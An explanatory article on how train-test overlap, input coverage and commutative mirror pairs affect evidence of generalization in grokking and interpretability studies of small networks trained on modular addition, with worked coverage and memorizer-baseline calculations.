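# Train-test overlap and input coverage in interpretability studies of small algorithmic tasks

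## How are networks trained and tested on small algorithmic tasks?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the numbers it computes between input and answer) to work out what procedure it carries out. This is hard to do with large language models, so they often begin with very small networks and with tasks whose rule they know and whose inputs they can list in full. The most common such task is addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers, dividing by p and keeping the remainder. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) likened the task to the fruit fly in biology, and *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) still calls it a standard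 testbed.

An input is an ordered pair (a, b) of integers from 0 to p − 1. The input space contains all p² such pairs, which is 25 when p is 5, 9,409 when p is 97, and 12,769 when p is 113. The table below covers the whole input space for p = 5, with 15 of its 25 answers filled in. Rows give a and columns give b.

| a + b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | | 4 |
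| **1** | 1 | | 3 | | 0 |
| **2** | | 3 | 4 | 0 | |
| **3** | 3 | | | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | | 0 | 1 | | |

The network has much less to go on than a reader who knows about remainders and can fill in the blanks at once. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) represents each number as a separate token with no internal structure, so nothing in the input marks 3 as the neighbor of 4. The paper compares the task to a Sudoku, because the network can learn what a symbol means only from the filled cells in which it occurs. Addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) are therefore the same task for the network, since renaming the symbols turns one table into the other.

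The filled cells are the training set. For each one, the network produces p scores, one per candidate answer, and predicts the candidate with the highest score. A loss function turns the scores into a penalty, which is large when the right answer gets a low probability, and each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty over the training pairs. The blank cells are the held-out set, which many papers call the "test set" or "validation set". The researcher uses them only to measure how often the network is right, not to adjust the weights. Usually, the researcher lists the whole input space and randomly chooses which cells to leave blank. This is called a random split, and the share of the table used for training is the training fraction, 60% in the example.

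Two very different networks can fit the filled cells perfectly. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates this with a few cells of this same table. A lookup table that stores 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 has no entry for 2 + 4, whereas a network that carries out the addition gives 1. Memorization means getting the training answers right by a method that does not work on other inputs. Generalization means getting the right answers on inputs outside the training set. A useful baseline is the memorizer, a hypothetical learner that stores every training answer and guesses on everything else. It scores 100% on the filled cells and about one in p on the blank ones, which is 20% for p = 5 and roughly 1% for p = 97.

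Researchers often add weight decay to training, which tends to favor learning the rule over memorizing a lookup table. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion at each step. In most of Power and colleagues' runs, the proportion was one part in a thousand, so a weight would fall to about 37% of its size after a thousand steps unless updates from the loss counteracted the decay. The usual explanation for why decay helps is that one shared rule can cover the whole table with less total weight than thousands of separately stored answers. In experiments on a related toy task, however, Pearce and colleagues found that too little decay left their networks stuck with memorized answers and too much kept them from learning anything.

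### Generalization that arrives late

The field goes back to experiments by Power and colleagues, who trained a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) with about 400,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The tasks included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials such as x² + y², a hybrid operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, and the composition of permutations of five objects. For each run, they randomly selected a fraction of all the equations for training and kept the rest for validation.

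Power and colleagues' best-known result concerns division. They trained a network on half of the 9,312 possible equations (97 × 96, since division by zero is excluded). Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorized its training half and would never do more. Power and colleagues called the late rise grokking, meaning generalization that appears long after the network has fitted its training data. Zhao measures the delay as the step at which held-out accuracy passes some threshold divided by the step at which training accuracy passes it. This ratio is around a thousand for the division run.

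The delay depends heavily on the settings. Power and colleagues saw it mostly when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed generalization; with more data, training and held-out accuracy rose together. The experiments in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) use only 20% of the table modulo 97 (1,882 of 9,409 pairs) to produce the delay. Some runs do not reach high held-out accuracy during training. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) trained a plain baseline transformer ten times on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, and only two runs passed 95% held-out accuracy within 50,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

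The role of weight decay in grokking is not settled, but grokking does not always require it. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. However, they left it out of the run that produced their famous division curve, to show how late generalization can begin. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied addition modulo 113 and found no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning a pressure toward simpler solutions. The two experiments used different operations and network depths, so both results can be correct.

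### An algorithm made of angles

High held-out accuracy shows that a network has learned more than a set of stored answers, but it doesn't show what else the network has learned. To investigate this, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 input pairs (about 3,830) for training and the rest for testing. The network fitted the training pairs early and generalized after roughly 10,000 epochs. They then analyzed the trained network and found that it used trigonometry to do the addition.

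For example, when p = 5, the numbers 0 to 4 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with each number n at an angle of 72n degrees. Adding the angles of 2 and 4 gives 144° + 288° = 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the angle of 1. A circle suits remainders because a full turn returns to the same point. Each candidate answer's score is the cosine of the difference between its angle and the summed angle. Candidate 1 scores 1, candidates 0 and 2 score about 0.31, and candidates 3 and 4 score about −0.81, so candidate 1 has the highest score and is the answer.

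The network does the same computation in four steps. In these steps, w stands for 2πk/p, where the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle.

1. The embedding, the layer that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers multiply these and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine.
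3. The output layer gives each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c equals a + b modulo p.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

The last step matters because a single frequency separates neighboring answers poorly when p is large. Modulo 113, with k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbors score about 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, each neighbor's average score falls to about −0.39, while the right answer still scores 1.

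A statement such as "this network adds angles" is a mechanistic claim, meaning that it describes which algorithm a network's weights and activations carry out rather than how often the network is right. Nanda and colleagues backed theirs with several kinds of evidence. The weights and activations were strongly periodic. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, a simple formula in a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others improved it slightly. They also repeated these deletions during training, using measures called restricted and excluded loss, which let them follow the algorithm as it formed.

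*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) later showed that the trigonometric algorithm is a special case of one that works for any finite group (a finite set with an operation that is associative, has a neutral element and can always be undone). The networks analyzed since then do not all use the same circuit for modular addition, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) places the known variants under one abstract scheme.

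### Why so much rests on the blank cells

A network can reach perfect training accuracy by memorizing its examples, so training accuracy alone doesn't show whether it has learned an algorithm. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues' networks memorized the training set but did not generalize within the allotted number of steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. The same kind of network also reached 100% training accuracy when the researchers replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers to other equations, so it had enough capacity to memorize many exceptions.

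Held-out accuracy shows whether a network has done more than memorize its training data. Nanda and colleagues kept about 8,939 pairs out of training, and a network that had only memorized the training pairs would get around 79 of these right by chance. A network that gets nearly all of them right must be doing something else. The small input space also makes the test unusually clean. Zhao notes that the held-out inputs are the missing entries of the same finite table, and since researchers can run the network on every one of them, the score has no sampling error. Researchers therefore usually treat high held-out accuracy as grounds for saying that there is an algorithm to find, and then try to identify it.

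High test accuracy is evidence that a network has generalized only if the training examples do not give away the answers to the test examples. Nanda and Tom Lieberum raised this concern in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the 2022 post that grew into the paper. They wrote that earlier demonstrations of grokking used tasks with very few possible inputs and trained on a substantial part of them, so the network might be doing "some kind of clever interpolation". "Interpolation" is vague, but three more specific problems can undermine the evidence: test inputs can repeat training inputs, test inputs can be equivalent to training inputs, and the training set can cover every possible input.

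A repeat is an input that appears in both the training set and the test set. Listing every possible input and splitting the list once prevents repeats. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic via Position Curriculum* (2026) describes a "disjoint-pair" split of this kind, with 4,704 training pairs and 4,705 test pairs modulo 97, whose stated purpose is to prevent memorization of pairs. Code that draws training and test examples independently does not prevent repeats, which can easily occur when the input space holds only a few thousand pairs.

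Even when the training and test sets are disjoint, a test input can be equivalent to a training input. The order of the numbers doesn't affect a sum, so (2, 4) and (4, 2) have the same answer. In the table above, the cell for 2 + 4 is blank, but the cell for 4 + 2 contains the answer, and the same is true of six of the ten blank cells. A learner that stored fifteen answers and ignored order would get those six right without doing any addition. Some networks ignore order by construction. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) uses a network that first adds the embeddings of the two numbers, as do the simpler networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. For such a network, (2, 4) and (4, 2) are the same input, so a test set that shares no ordered pairs with the training set can still contain exact repeats. Train-test contamination is the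 general term for any case in which the answer to a test input was available in training, through an exact repeat or an equivalent input.

Coverage is the share of possible inputs that appear in training at least once. At 100% coverage, no inputs are left for a held-out test set. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses full coverage in most of its experiments, training on all 529 pairs modulo 23 because this made training more stable and the network easier to interpret. It keeps the usual train-test split for its study of grokking. With full coverage, a lookup table with 529 entries would match the network's accuracy on every possible input, so any evidence that the network learned an algorithm has to come from its internals. The paper did find clean single-frequency waves in the weights.

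## How much of a randomly drawn test set has the network already seen?

The overlap depends on how the researcher picks the examples. In a list-and-split scheme, the random split described earlier, the network has seen none of the test set. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* uses the same split in all its experiments, so the choice of pairs can't explain differences between its runs.

With independent draws, a program picks a and b at random for each training example and again for each test example, so the same pair can land in both sets. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025), a paper on speeding up grokking, describes its modular arithmetic training data as independent uniform samples, which would mean independent draws. But in the same sentence it calls the samples a fraction of all p² combinations, which sounds more like list-and-split. The two schemes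 produce very different test sets.

With fresh batches, the program draws a new random batch at every training step instead of reusing a fixed training set, and the test set is one more random draw. This works well when the input space is very large, because inputs almost never repeat and each new batch is a fair test until the network trains on it. Nanda and colleagues trained on fresh data for some tasks other than modular addition, and saw no grokking in those runs.

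Random sampling causes much train-test overlap only when the input space is small. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob also trained networks on sparse parity, where the network must work out whether a few secret positions in a string of bits contain an even or odd number of ones. Their shortest strings had 50 bits, which allows about 10¹⁵ different strings, so a million random training examples would cover roughly a billionth of them. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, and random sampling produces the first repeat after about 140 draws on average.

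### Coverage after n random draws

Suppose a program makes n independent draws from N equally likely inputs. One draw misses a particular input with probability 1 − 1/N, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. This is also the share of the input space that should still be unseen, on average, after n draws. The expected coverage is therefore

c = 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/N).

A random test item has probability c of being in the training data. The memorizer gets those items right, plus one in p of the rest, so its expected score is

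c + (1 − c)/p.

For p = 113, the two formulas give these values:

| Random draws | Batches of 256 | Expected coverage | Pairs still unseen | Memorizer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,830 | 15 | 25.9% | 9,460 | 26.6% |
| 12,769 | 50 | 63.2% | 4,697 | 63.5% |
| 25,600 | 100 | 86.5% | 1,720 | 86.7% |
| 64,000 | 250 | 99.3% | 85 | 99.3% |

The top row uses 3,830 independent draws, which matches the number of training pairs Nanda and colleagues used, 30% of the table. About 520 of the draws are repeats, so they cover less than 30%. The memorizer still scores 26.6% on a randomly drawn test set, compared with 0.9% on the held-out set from a list-and-split. In the last row its score is nearly perfect, although it has learned nothing about addition.

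Seeing every pair takes longer because new pairs become rare. When k pairs remain unseen, each draw finds one of them with probability k/N, so the next new pair takes N/k draws on average. Summing from k = N down to k = 1 gives about N(ln N + 0.577) draws. For N = 12,769, that is roughly 128,000 draws, or some 500 batches of 256. The last pair alone takes 12,769 draws on average. A run of 10,000 steps on fresh batches would typically cover every pair in the first twentieth of training.

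The memorizer is a generous baseline because it stores an answer after seeing a pair once, while a real network may need to see the same pair many times. A score above the baseline is therefore evidence of generalization even when the test set is contaminated. Suppose a network scores 95% on random test items after 100 batches. If it gets every seen pair right, those contribute 86.5 percentage points, and it must also get about 63% of the unseen pairs right to reach 95%. After 250 batches, the same score would be no evidence of generalization, because the memorizer would score higher.

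### Drawing repeatedly from a fixed training set

Researchers often report sampling batches "with replacement". This creates no overlap between training and test data if the batches come only from a training set already separated from the test set. For example, Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, split the 9,409 pairs modulo 97 in half, kept that split for every run, and trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 512 drawn with replacement.

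Each training pair came up more than 3,000 times on average. By the coverage arithmetic above, the network would have seen the whole training half of the table after about 83 steps. However long training lasts, coverage of the full input space stops at 50%, and the memorizer still scores about 1% on the held-out pairs. To tell this repetition from contamination, a reader needs to know whether the program drew its batches from the training half or from the whole table.

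### Measuring accuracy on unseen inputs

When a test set repeats training inputs, the remedy is to leave them out of the score. Unseen-input accuracy is accuracy on only the inputs that never appeared in training. Statisticians usually work with the corresponding error rate, called off-training-set error. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues define it in *Generalization to Unseen Cases* as the probability of a wrong answer given that the input is not in the training data. They call the more usual measure i.i.d. error (for "independent and identically distributed"). It is the probability of a wrong answer on a new draw from the same source as the training data, whether or not the input was in the training data.

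David Wolpert's 1996 paper *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* uses off-training-set error, which is measured only on inputs outside the training set. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explained that he wanted to "mod out" a learner's ability to reproduce its training set, since counting it can give misleading results. The 1996 paper shows that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, as many possible target rules favor one as favor the other.

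The small table for p = 5 has ten blank cells, and there are 5¹⁰ ways to fill them, or nearly ten million. Every learner, including one that does addition, gets 20% of the blank cells right on average across all of these. The filled cells alone can't single out addition, so a network that fills in the blanks correctly must have some bias, from its design or its training method, that suits addition. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept that a learner working from data alone needs such a bias, but they reject the stronger conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified.

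A researcher with a mixed test set can recover unseen-input accuracy if there is a record of which test items appeared in training. Let s be the share of test items that did. Then

overall accuracy = s × (accuracy on seen items) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on unseen items).

Suppose a network scores 95% on a test set in which 90% of the items appeared in training, and it gets all of those right. The seen items account for 90 of the 95 percentage points. The other 5 come from the unseen 10% of the test set, so the network is right on only 50% of unseen items.

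In the worst case, a network that scores 95% when only 10% of draws are new gets half of the unseen items wrong. Roos and colleagues prove that off-training-set error can be no larger than i.i.d. error divided by the share of draws that are new, which here is 5% divided by 10%, or 50%. This worst case assumes that the network gets every seen item right. If it got only 98% of them right, its accuracy on unseen items would have to be 68%, so the researcher needs to measure accuracy on the seen items instead of assuming that it is perfect. The estimate for unseen items is also noisier than the overall score. In a test set of 1,000 items, the 50% would rest on only 100 of them and could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

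For modular addition, the researcher can avoid this noise by listing the unseen pairs and running the network on all of them. After 250 random batches at p = 113, about 85 pairs would remain unseen, and a memorizer would get fewer than one of them right on average. Getting all 85 right would rule out guessing, though nearly all of them would have their mirror pairs in the training data.

Repeats also turn up in ordinary datasets. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audited the UCR archive, a widely used collection of 128 time-series datasets, and found exact copies of training examples in the test sets of 17 of them. In one, called PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test examples were copies. A classifier that scored 90% on that test set and got every copy right would be right on about 84% of the other examples. The audit also compared a classifier called MiniRocket trained with and without the duplicates,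 and found that the duplicates had inflated its test accuracy on several datasets.

### Estimating coverage when the inputs cannot be listed

The coverage formula assumes that every input is equally likely and that the researcher knows how many there are. When either condition fails, the researcher can instead use the missing mass, the probability that the next draw will be an input that has not appeared before. For uniform draws from a known list, the missing mass is 1 − c.

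The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next draw is new in 1953, now usually called the Good–Turing estimator. It divides the number of inputs that appear exactly once in the sample by the number of draws. Suppose ten draws give A, B, A, C, D, A, E, B, F, A. Four letters appear exactly once (C, D, E and F), so the estimated chance is 40%.

The estimator works because a draw whose letter appears nowhere else in the sample would have been new to someone who had seen only the other nine. Checking each of the ten draws this way gives the share whose letter appears once. The estimator also agrees with the coverage formula where both apply. In 12,769 random draws from the table modulo 113, about 4,700 pairs should appear exactly once. Dividing by 12,769 gives 36.8%, which matches the share of the table still unseen.

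Roos and colleagues found the existing guarantees based on Good–Turing too loose for samples of ordinary size, so they derived a new upper limit on coverage from the number of repeats in the training data. The same limit applies to the gap between i.i.d. error and off-training-set error, which can't exceed coverage. For the Adult dataset, with 25 repeats in 32,562 examples, the limit was about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. For one breast cancer dataset, with 236 repeats in 699 examples, it was 100 points, which is uninformative. A sample of 12,769 random pairs modulo 113 would have a slightly higher rate of repeats than the breast cancer data.

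Missing mass also helps analyze learners between a memorizer and a complete algorithm. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, study a predictor that combines a general rule with a stored list of exceptions. It makes a mistake only when an input is new and the rule gets it wrong. Suppose the rule is right on 60% of the addition table and training has covered a random 90% of the table. The predictor then gets 40% of the remaining 10% wrong, so it scores 96% on a random test set, compared with 100% on its training data and 60% on unseen inputs.

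Feldman and colleagues estimate this predictor's error without new test data by counting the examples that appear exactly once and that the rule gets wrong, then dividing by the number of draws. They prove that the estimate is accurate under certain limits on how closely the rule can adapt to the sample. The calculation requires access to the rule without its list of exceptions. This method can't be applied directly to a trained network, which may mix general computation with stored answers and doesn't come with the two separated.

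### When repeats belong in the test

Not everyone accepts that seen inputs should be left out. A theorem of Wolpert's holds that low training error does not guarantee low off-training-set error without assumptions about the target rule. *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (2019) shows that the theorem applies only when the training and test distributions do not overlap, and argues that this situation has limited relevance to machine learning. If a deployed system will meet the same inputs again, its users benefit from stored answers. For example, a service that only adds two numbers modulo 113 could answer every query correctly from a lookup table with 12,769 entries.

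Work on data leakage (test information reaching the model during training) also allows some dependence between training and test data. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) counts such dependence as leakage unless the scientific claim is about a distribution with the same dependence. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) reports an experiment on synthetic data in which leaking more of the test set into training inflated test scores. It still accepts duplicates across the two sets when they reflect what future samples will look like.

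Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that when labels are noisy, a learner still has something to estimate about inputs it has already seen. This is a good reason to keep seen inputs in the test set for many medical or commercial datasets, where identical records can have different outcomes. It does not apply to modular addition, where one example of an input determines its answer.

The objection is sound for deployment, where i.i.d. error is the right measure of how often a network will be wrong on inputs drawn from the same distribution as its training data. But interpretability researchers train networks on modular addition to find out what the networks have learned. They therefore need unseen-input accuracy, which measures how often a network is right on inputs whose answers it was never given.

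In most of machine learning, it makes little difference whether the error rate is measured on all inputs or only on unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, where all combinations are equally likely. With up to a million training examples, the expected gap between the two error rates is at most about one in a million. But if the training set is 12,769 random draws from the table modulo 113, a memorizer would be right on 63.5% of all inputs and 0.9% of unseen ones.

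## When is a held-out input the same problem in another form?

Every pair (a, b) of different numbers has a mirror pair (b, a) with the same sum. A random split of ordered pairs places the two pairs independently, so often one lands in training and the other in the held-out set. Because they are different ordered pairs, a check for repeated inputs does not flag them, and unseen-input accuracy counts the held-out pair as unseen.

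The table modulo 97 has 9,409 ordered pairs. In 97 of them both numbers are the same, so swapping them changes nothing. The other 9,312 form 4,656 couples, each consisting of a pair and the same pair in reverse order. If a fraction f of the table is used for training, both members of a couple land in training with probability about f², both are held out with probability about (1 − f)², and the split divides them with probability about 2f(1 − f). At f = 0.5, this gives about 1,164 couples wholly in training, 1,164 wholly held out and 2,328 divided. The effect of a divided couple on the test depends on whether the network can distinguish the two orders.

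### Networks that add the two embeddings

A network that begins by adding the two numbers' embeddings can't get (2, 4) right and (4, 2) wrong, because both orders give the same sum. If one order is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test example is therefore an exact repeat for that network.

The memorizer baseline needs a small change to cover this case. Consider an order-blind memorizer, which stores each training answer under both orders and guesses on everything else. A random held-out pair consists of two different numbers with probability 1 − 1/p. When it does, its mirror pair is in training with probability almost exactly f, because the split treats the mirror pair like any other. The order-blind memorizer therefore knows a share q = f(1 − 1/p) of the held-out answers and guesses the rest, which gives

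score = q + (1 − q)/p.

For large p this is close to f. The table gives the score for p = 97 and the share of unordered pairs that appear in training in at least one order.

| Training fraction f | Unordered pairs seen in training | Order-blind memorizer's score on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 79% |

An ordinary memorizer, which treats (2, 4) and (4, 2) as unrelated, would score about 1% in every row.

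A plateau of this kind appears in a forum exchange about a grokking experiment. Validation accuracy started to rise while training accuracy was still rising, and the experimenter wondered whether this was because the split had put x + y in training and y + x in validation. A reader pointed out that validation accuracy was almost 0.5 once training accuracy reached 1, about what a network would score if it had learned commutativity (the rule that order doesn't matter) and nothing else about the operation. On this reading, the grokking came later, at around 1,500 steps. A score of 0.5 fits the table if the experimenter trained on half of the pairs.

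Two papers from 2026 use ordered pairs with models that add the two inputs' embeddings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trains on 20% of the pairs modulo 97 and tests on the other 7,527. Its MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, plain stacks of layers) add the embeddings. In the paper's plot for one of them, training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000. Test accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps, then rose sharply and crossed 99% at step 33,000.

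With 97 possible answers, chance is about 1%, well below the 19.9% that the paper describes as "near chance". The plateau is almost exactly what a memorizer that ignores input order would score. It would get 19.8% from mirror pairs alone, and random guesses on the remaining pairs would add less than a point.

The late generalization in this run is still real. Final test accuracy was about 99.35%, which means roughly 49 errors. Even if all of them were on the 6,040 or so held-out pairs with no mirror pair in training, the network would be right on 99.2% of those pairs.

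The paper's comparison of architectures is harder to interpret because the MLPs had commutativity built in, while the transformers had to learn it from examples. The transformers used positional embeddings, extra numbers that mark the place of each symbol and so let a network tell (2, 4) from (4, 2). The MLPs' 20% of ordered pairs therefore gave them the answers to 36% of unordered ones, an advantage the transformers lacked. With each architecture at its best weight decay, the delay between fitting the training data and passing 99% test accuracy averaged 26,800 steps for the MLPs and 50,800 for the transformers. The paper concludes that architecture has a real but moderate effect. Removing the positional embeddings would have given these transformers the same advantage as the MLPs, since they average over the two positions before answering. Without that control, the cause of the gap is unclear.

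*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* uses ordered pairs modulo 113 and adds the embeddings to enforce commutativity at the input. It uses the same train-test split for all its weight-decay settings but doesn't give the training fraction or mention keeping mirror pairs on the same side of the split. Its training curves show loss instead of accuracy, so there is no accuracy plateau to compare with f.

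Such a plateau could easily go unnoticed in a loss curve. If the network is right on 30% of the held-out pairs and confidently wrong on the rest, the average loss is about 70% of its value when every pair is wrong, which is a small shift on a logarithmic axis. An ordinary random split would have put exact repeats in this test set too. This matters less here because the paper's main results are theorems about networks without nonlinear layers, and it presents the experiments only as qualitative support.

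### Networks that can see the order

A transformer with positional embeddings receives different inputs for (2, 4) and (4, 2), as does a network that takes the two numbers in separate input slots. For these networks, a held-out pair is a new input even if its mirror pair is in the training set, and having memorized the mirror pair's answer helps only if the network has learned that order doesn't matter. The network can learn this from cases where both a pair and its mirror are in the training set. Modulo 113 with a training fraction of f = 0.3, this is true of about 570 of the 6,328 mirror couples.

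Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, tested when a network learns that addition is commutative. They used a one-layer transformer with positional embeddings, trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. Their "abelian test" (named for groups in which order doesn't matter) measures how often the network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a, whether or not that answer is right. Although commutativity is a much simpler fact than addition, under standard training the network didn't respect it until it grokked, even on its own training pairs. For example, it could have 2 + 4 memorized and still give a different answer to 4 + 2.

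A network that has only memorized its training pairs still scores well above zero on the abelian test, because about 30% of those pairs have their mirror pair in training too. If Tan and Huang's network had given the same answer to every training pair and its mirror, held-out accuracy would have risen to about 30% before the network grokked. It did not, so mirror pairs helped little before then. The same is probably true of the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, since Tan and Huang copied its design and training fraction.

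Their result is hard to reconcile with the forum plateau, where validation accuracy was near 0.5 as soon as the network had fitted its training data. The amount of data may explain the difference, since the training set contains both orders of a quarter of all couples at f = 0.5, compared with 9% at f = 0.3. The forum network may also have had commutativity built in. The abelian test could separate these explanations where accuracy alone can't, because a network that adds its embeddings passes the test from the first step.

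Commutative operations seem easier to learn. Power and colleagues measured the best validation accuracy within 100,000 steps at different training fractions, averaged over three runs. Operations that are symmetric in their two inputs, such as x + y and x² + xy + y², tended to need less data than similar asymmetric ones, such as x − y and x² + xy + y² + x. The researchers suggested that this might depend partly on the architecture, because a transformer can easily learn a symmetric function by ignoring its positional embeddings. Their comparison doesn't isolate commutativity, since adding an x term changes the rule in other ways too.

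Choosing a non-commutative operation, as the forum reader suggested, removes most of the problem. Power and colleagues' grokking curve is for division, where a/b and b/a usually differ, so mirror pairs can't account for it. But non-commutative operations have equivalent inputs too. Subtraction gives the same answer for (a, b) and (−b, −a), so 1 − 3 and 2 − 4 both equal 3 modulo 5. A network can only exploit this if it has learned which symbols are negatives of each other, which is much more to learn than ignoring order.

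### Removing mirror pairs, and adding them

One can measure the effect of mirror pairs directly by training without them. Salah and Yevick (2024) did this in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, using a two-layer network that receives the two numbers in separate input slots. The network grokked addition modulo 53 when trained on half of the full table. They then kept only the pairs (a, b) with b at least as large as a, so that each sum appeared in one order. Training on half of these pairs gave a maximum test accuracy of 0.85. Results were similar when they changed the activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) or added a third layer.

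Salah and Yevick note that removing mirror pairs also shrinks the dataset, and they tried two ways to compensate. Raising the modulus to 75 restored about the original number of pairs, and test accuracy rose substantially but stayed below 1. Keeping the modulus at 53 and raising the training fraction to 0.8 restored generalization. The counts below follow from their settings.

| Modulus and data | Training fraction | Training pairs | Unordered pairs seen | Result |
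|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53, both orders | 0.5 | about 1,404 | about 1,060 (74%) | grokked |
| 53, one order | 0.5 | about 715 | about 715 (50%) | at most 0.85 |
| 75, one order | 0.5 | about 1,425 | about 1,425 (50%) | higher, but below 1 |
| 53, one order | 0.8 | about 1,145 | about 1,145 (80%) | generalized |

The network generalized only in the two settings where training covered at least 74% of the unordered pairs. The number of training pairs doesn't explain the results as well, since the network modulo 75 had the most and still didn't generalize, though a larger modulus is also a bigger task. Four settings are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that mirror pairs help mainly by letting a given training fraction cover more of the unordered pairs. Mirror pairs aren't essential, because the network generalized without them when it had enough data.

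Salah and Yevick's way of removing the mirror pairs may also have lowered the score by making some numbers rare in one slot. They kept only pairs in which b is at least a, so 52 appears in the first slot only once, in (52, 52). If that pair is held out, the network is never trained on 52 in the first slot. Of the 1,431 pairs, 110 contain a number that appears at most ten times in its slot, and the split holds out about half of those appearances. These pairs could account for part of the missing 15%. Keeping one randomly chosen order of each mirror pair would have avoided this imbalance.

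The opposite experiment, adding mirror pairs to the training data, usually helped models grok, but not reliably. In *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, Park, Kim and Kim (2024) trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and added (b, a) for every training pair (a, b), which they call commutative augmentation. With 5,000 training pairs, the average number of steps to grok addition fell from about 27,000 to 10,000, although the baseline varied enormously between runs. For multiplication it fell from about 33,000 to 7,400. With 4,000 training pairs, multiplication grokked only with augmentation, but addition took about twice as long with it as without. For x² + xy + y², augmentation gave no benefit at any of the three dataset sizes tested.

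Augmentation also turns equivalent inputs into exact repeats. With 3,000 training pairs, about 2,020 of the 6,409 held-out pairs have their mirror pair in training. Augmentation adds all of these held-out pairs to the training data, so unless the researcher removes them from the test set, the network trains on almost a third of its test set.

Neither addition network grokked when trained on 3,000 pairs. The baseline reached 33.5% accuracy and the augmented network 53.1%, a 20-point gain that could come from memorization or generalization, depending on which pairs the test included. The training pairs make up 31.9% of the full table, or 53.4% with their mirror pairs, so both scores are close to what memorization alone would give on the whole table. According to the paper's caption, however, the test used "full data besides training data", which seems to mean held-out pairs only. On those pairs,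 a network that memorized the training pairs and ignored the order of the inputs would score about 32%. The baseline's score would then fit a network that had learned commutativity and nothing more, but the augmented network would have needed to learn something else as well.

### Leak or legitimate structure?

Mirror pairs may be a flaw in the test, but Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, see them as part of what makes learning possible. They argue that a network first memorizes, then generalizes as it acquires the symmetries of the task, and finally arranges its embeddings into a regular shape such as a circle. For addition, the symmetries are commutativity and associativity, the rule that (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z). When the training data contain examples related by these rules, a network can keep learning from them after it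 has fitted every training answer.

Hwang and Park measure how far a network violates a symmetry. For commutativity, they take the probabilities that the network assigns to the possible answers for (a, b) and for (b, a), which can be written P and Q, and compute

½[KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)], where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q).

The commutativity violation is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for both orders of the inputs. Suppose a network puts 0.9 on one answer and 0.1 on another for (2, 4), and the reverse for (4, 2). The violation is about 1.76. If it instead puts 0.8 and 0.2 on those answers for (4, 2), the violation is about 0.04. The associativity measure compares the network's predictions along the two ways of grouping three numbers.

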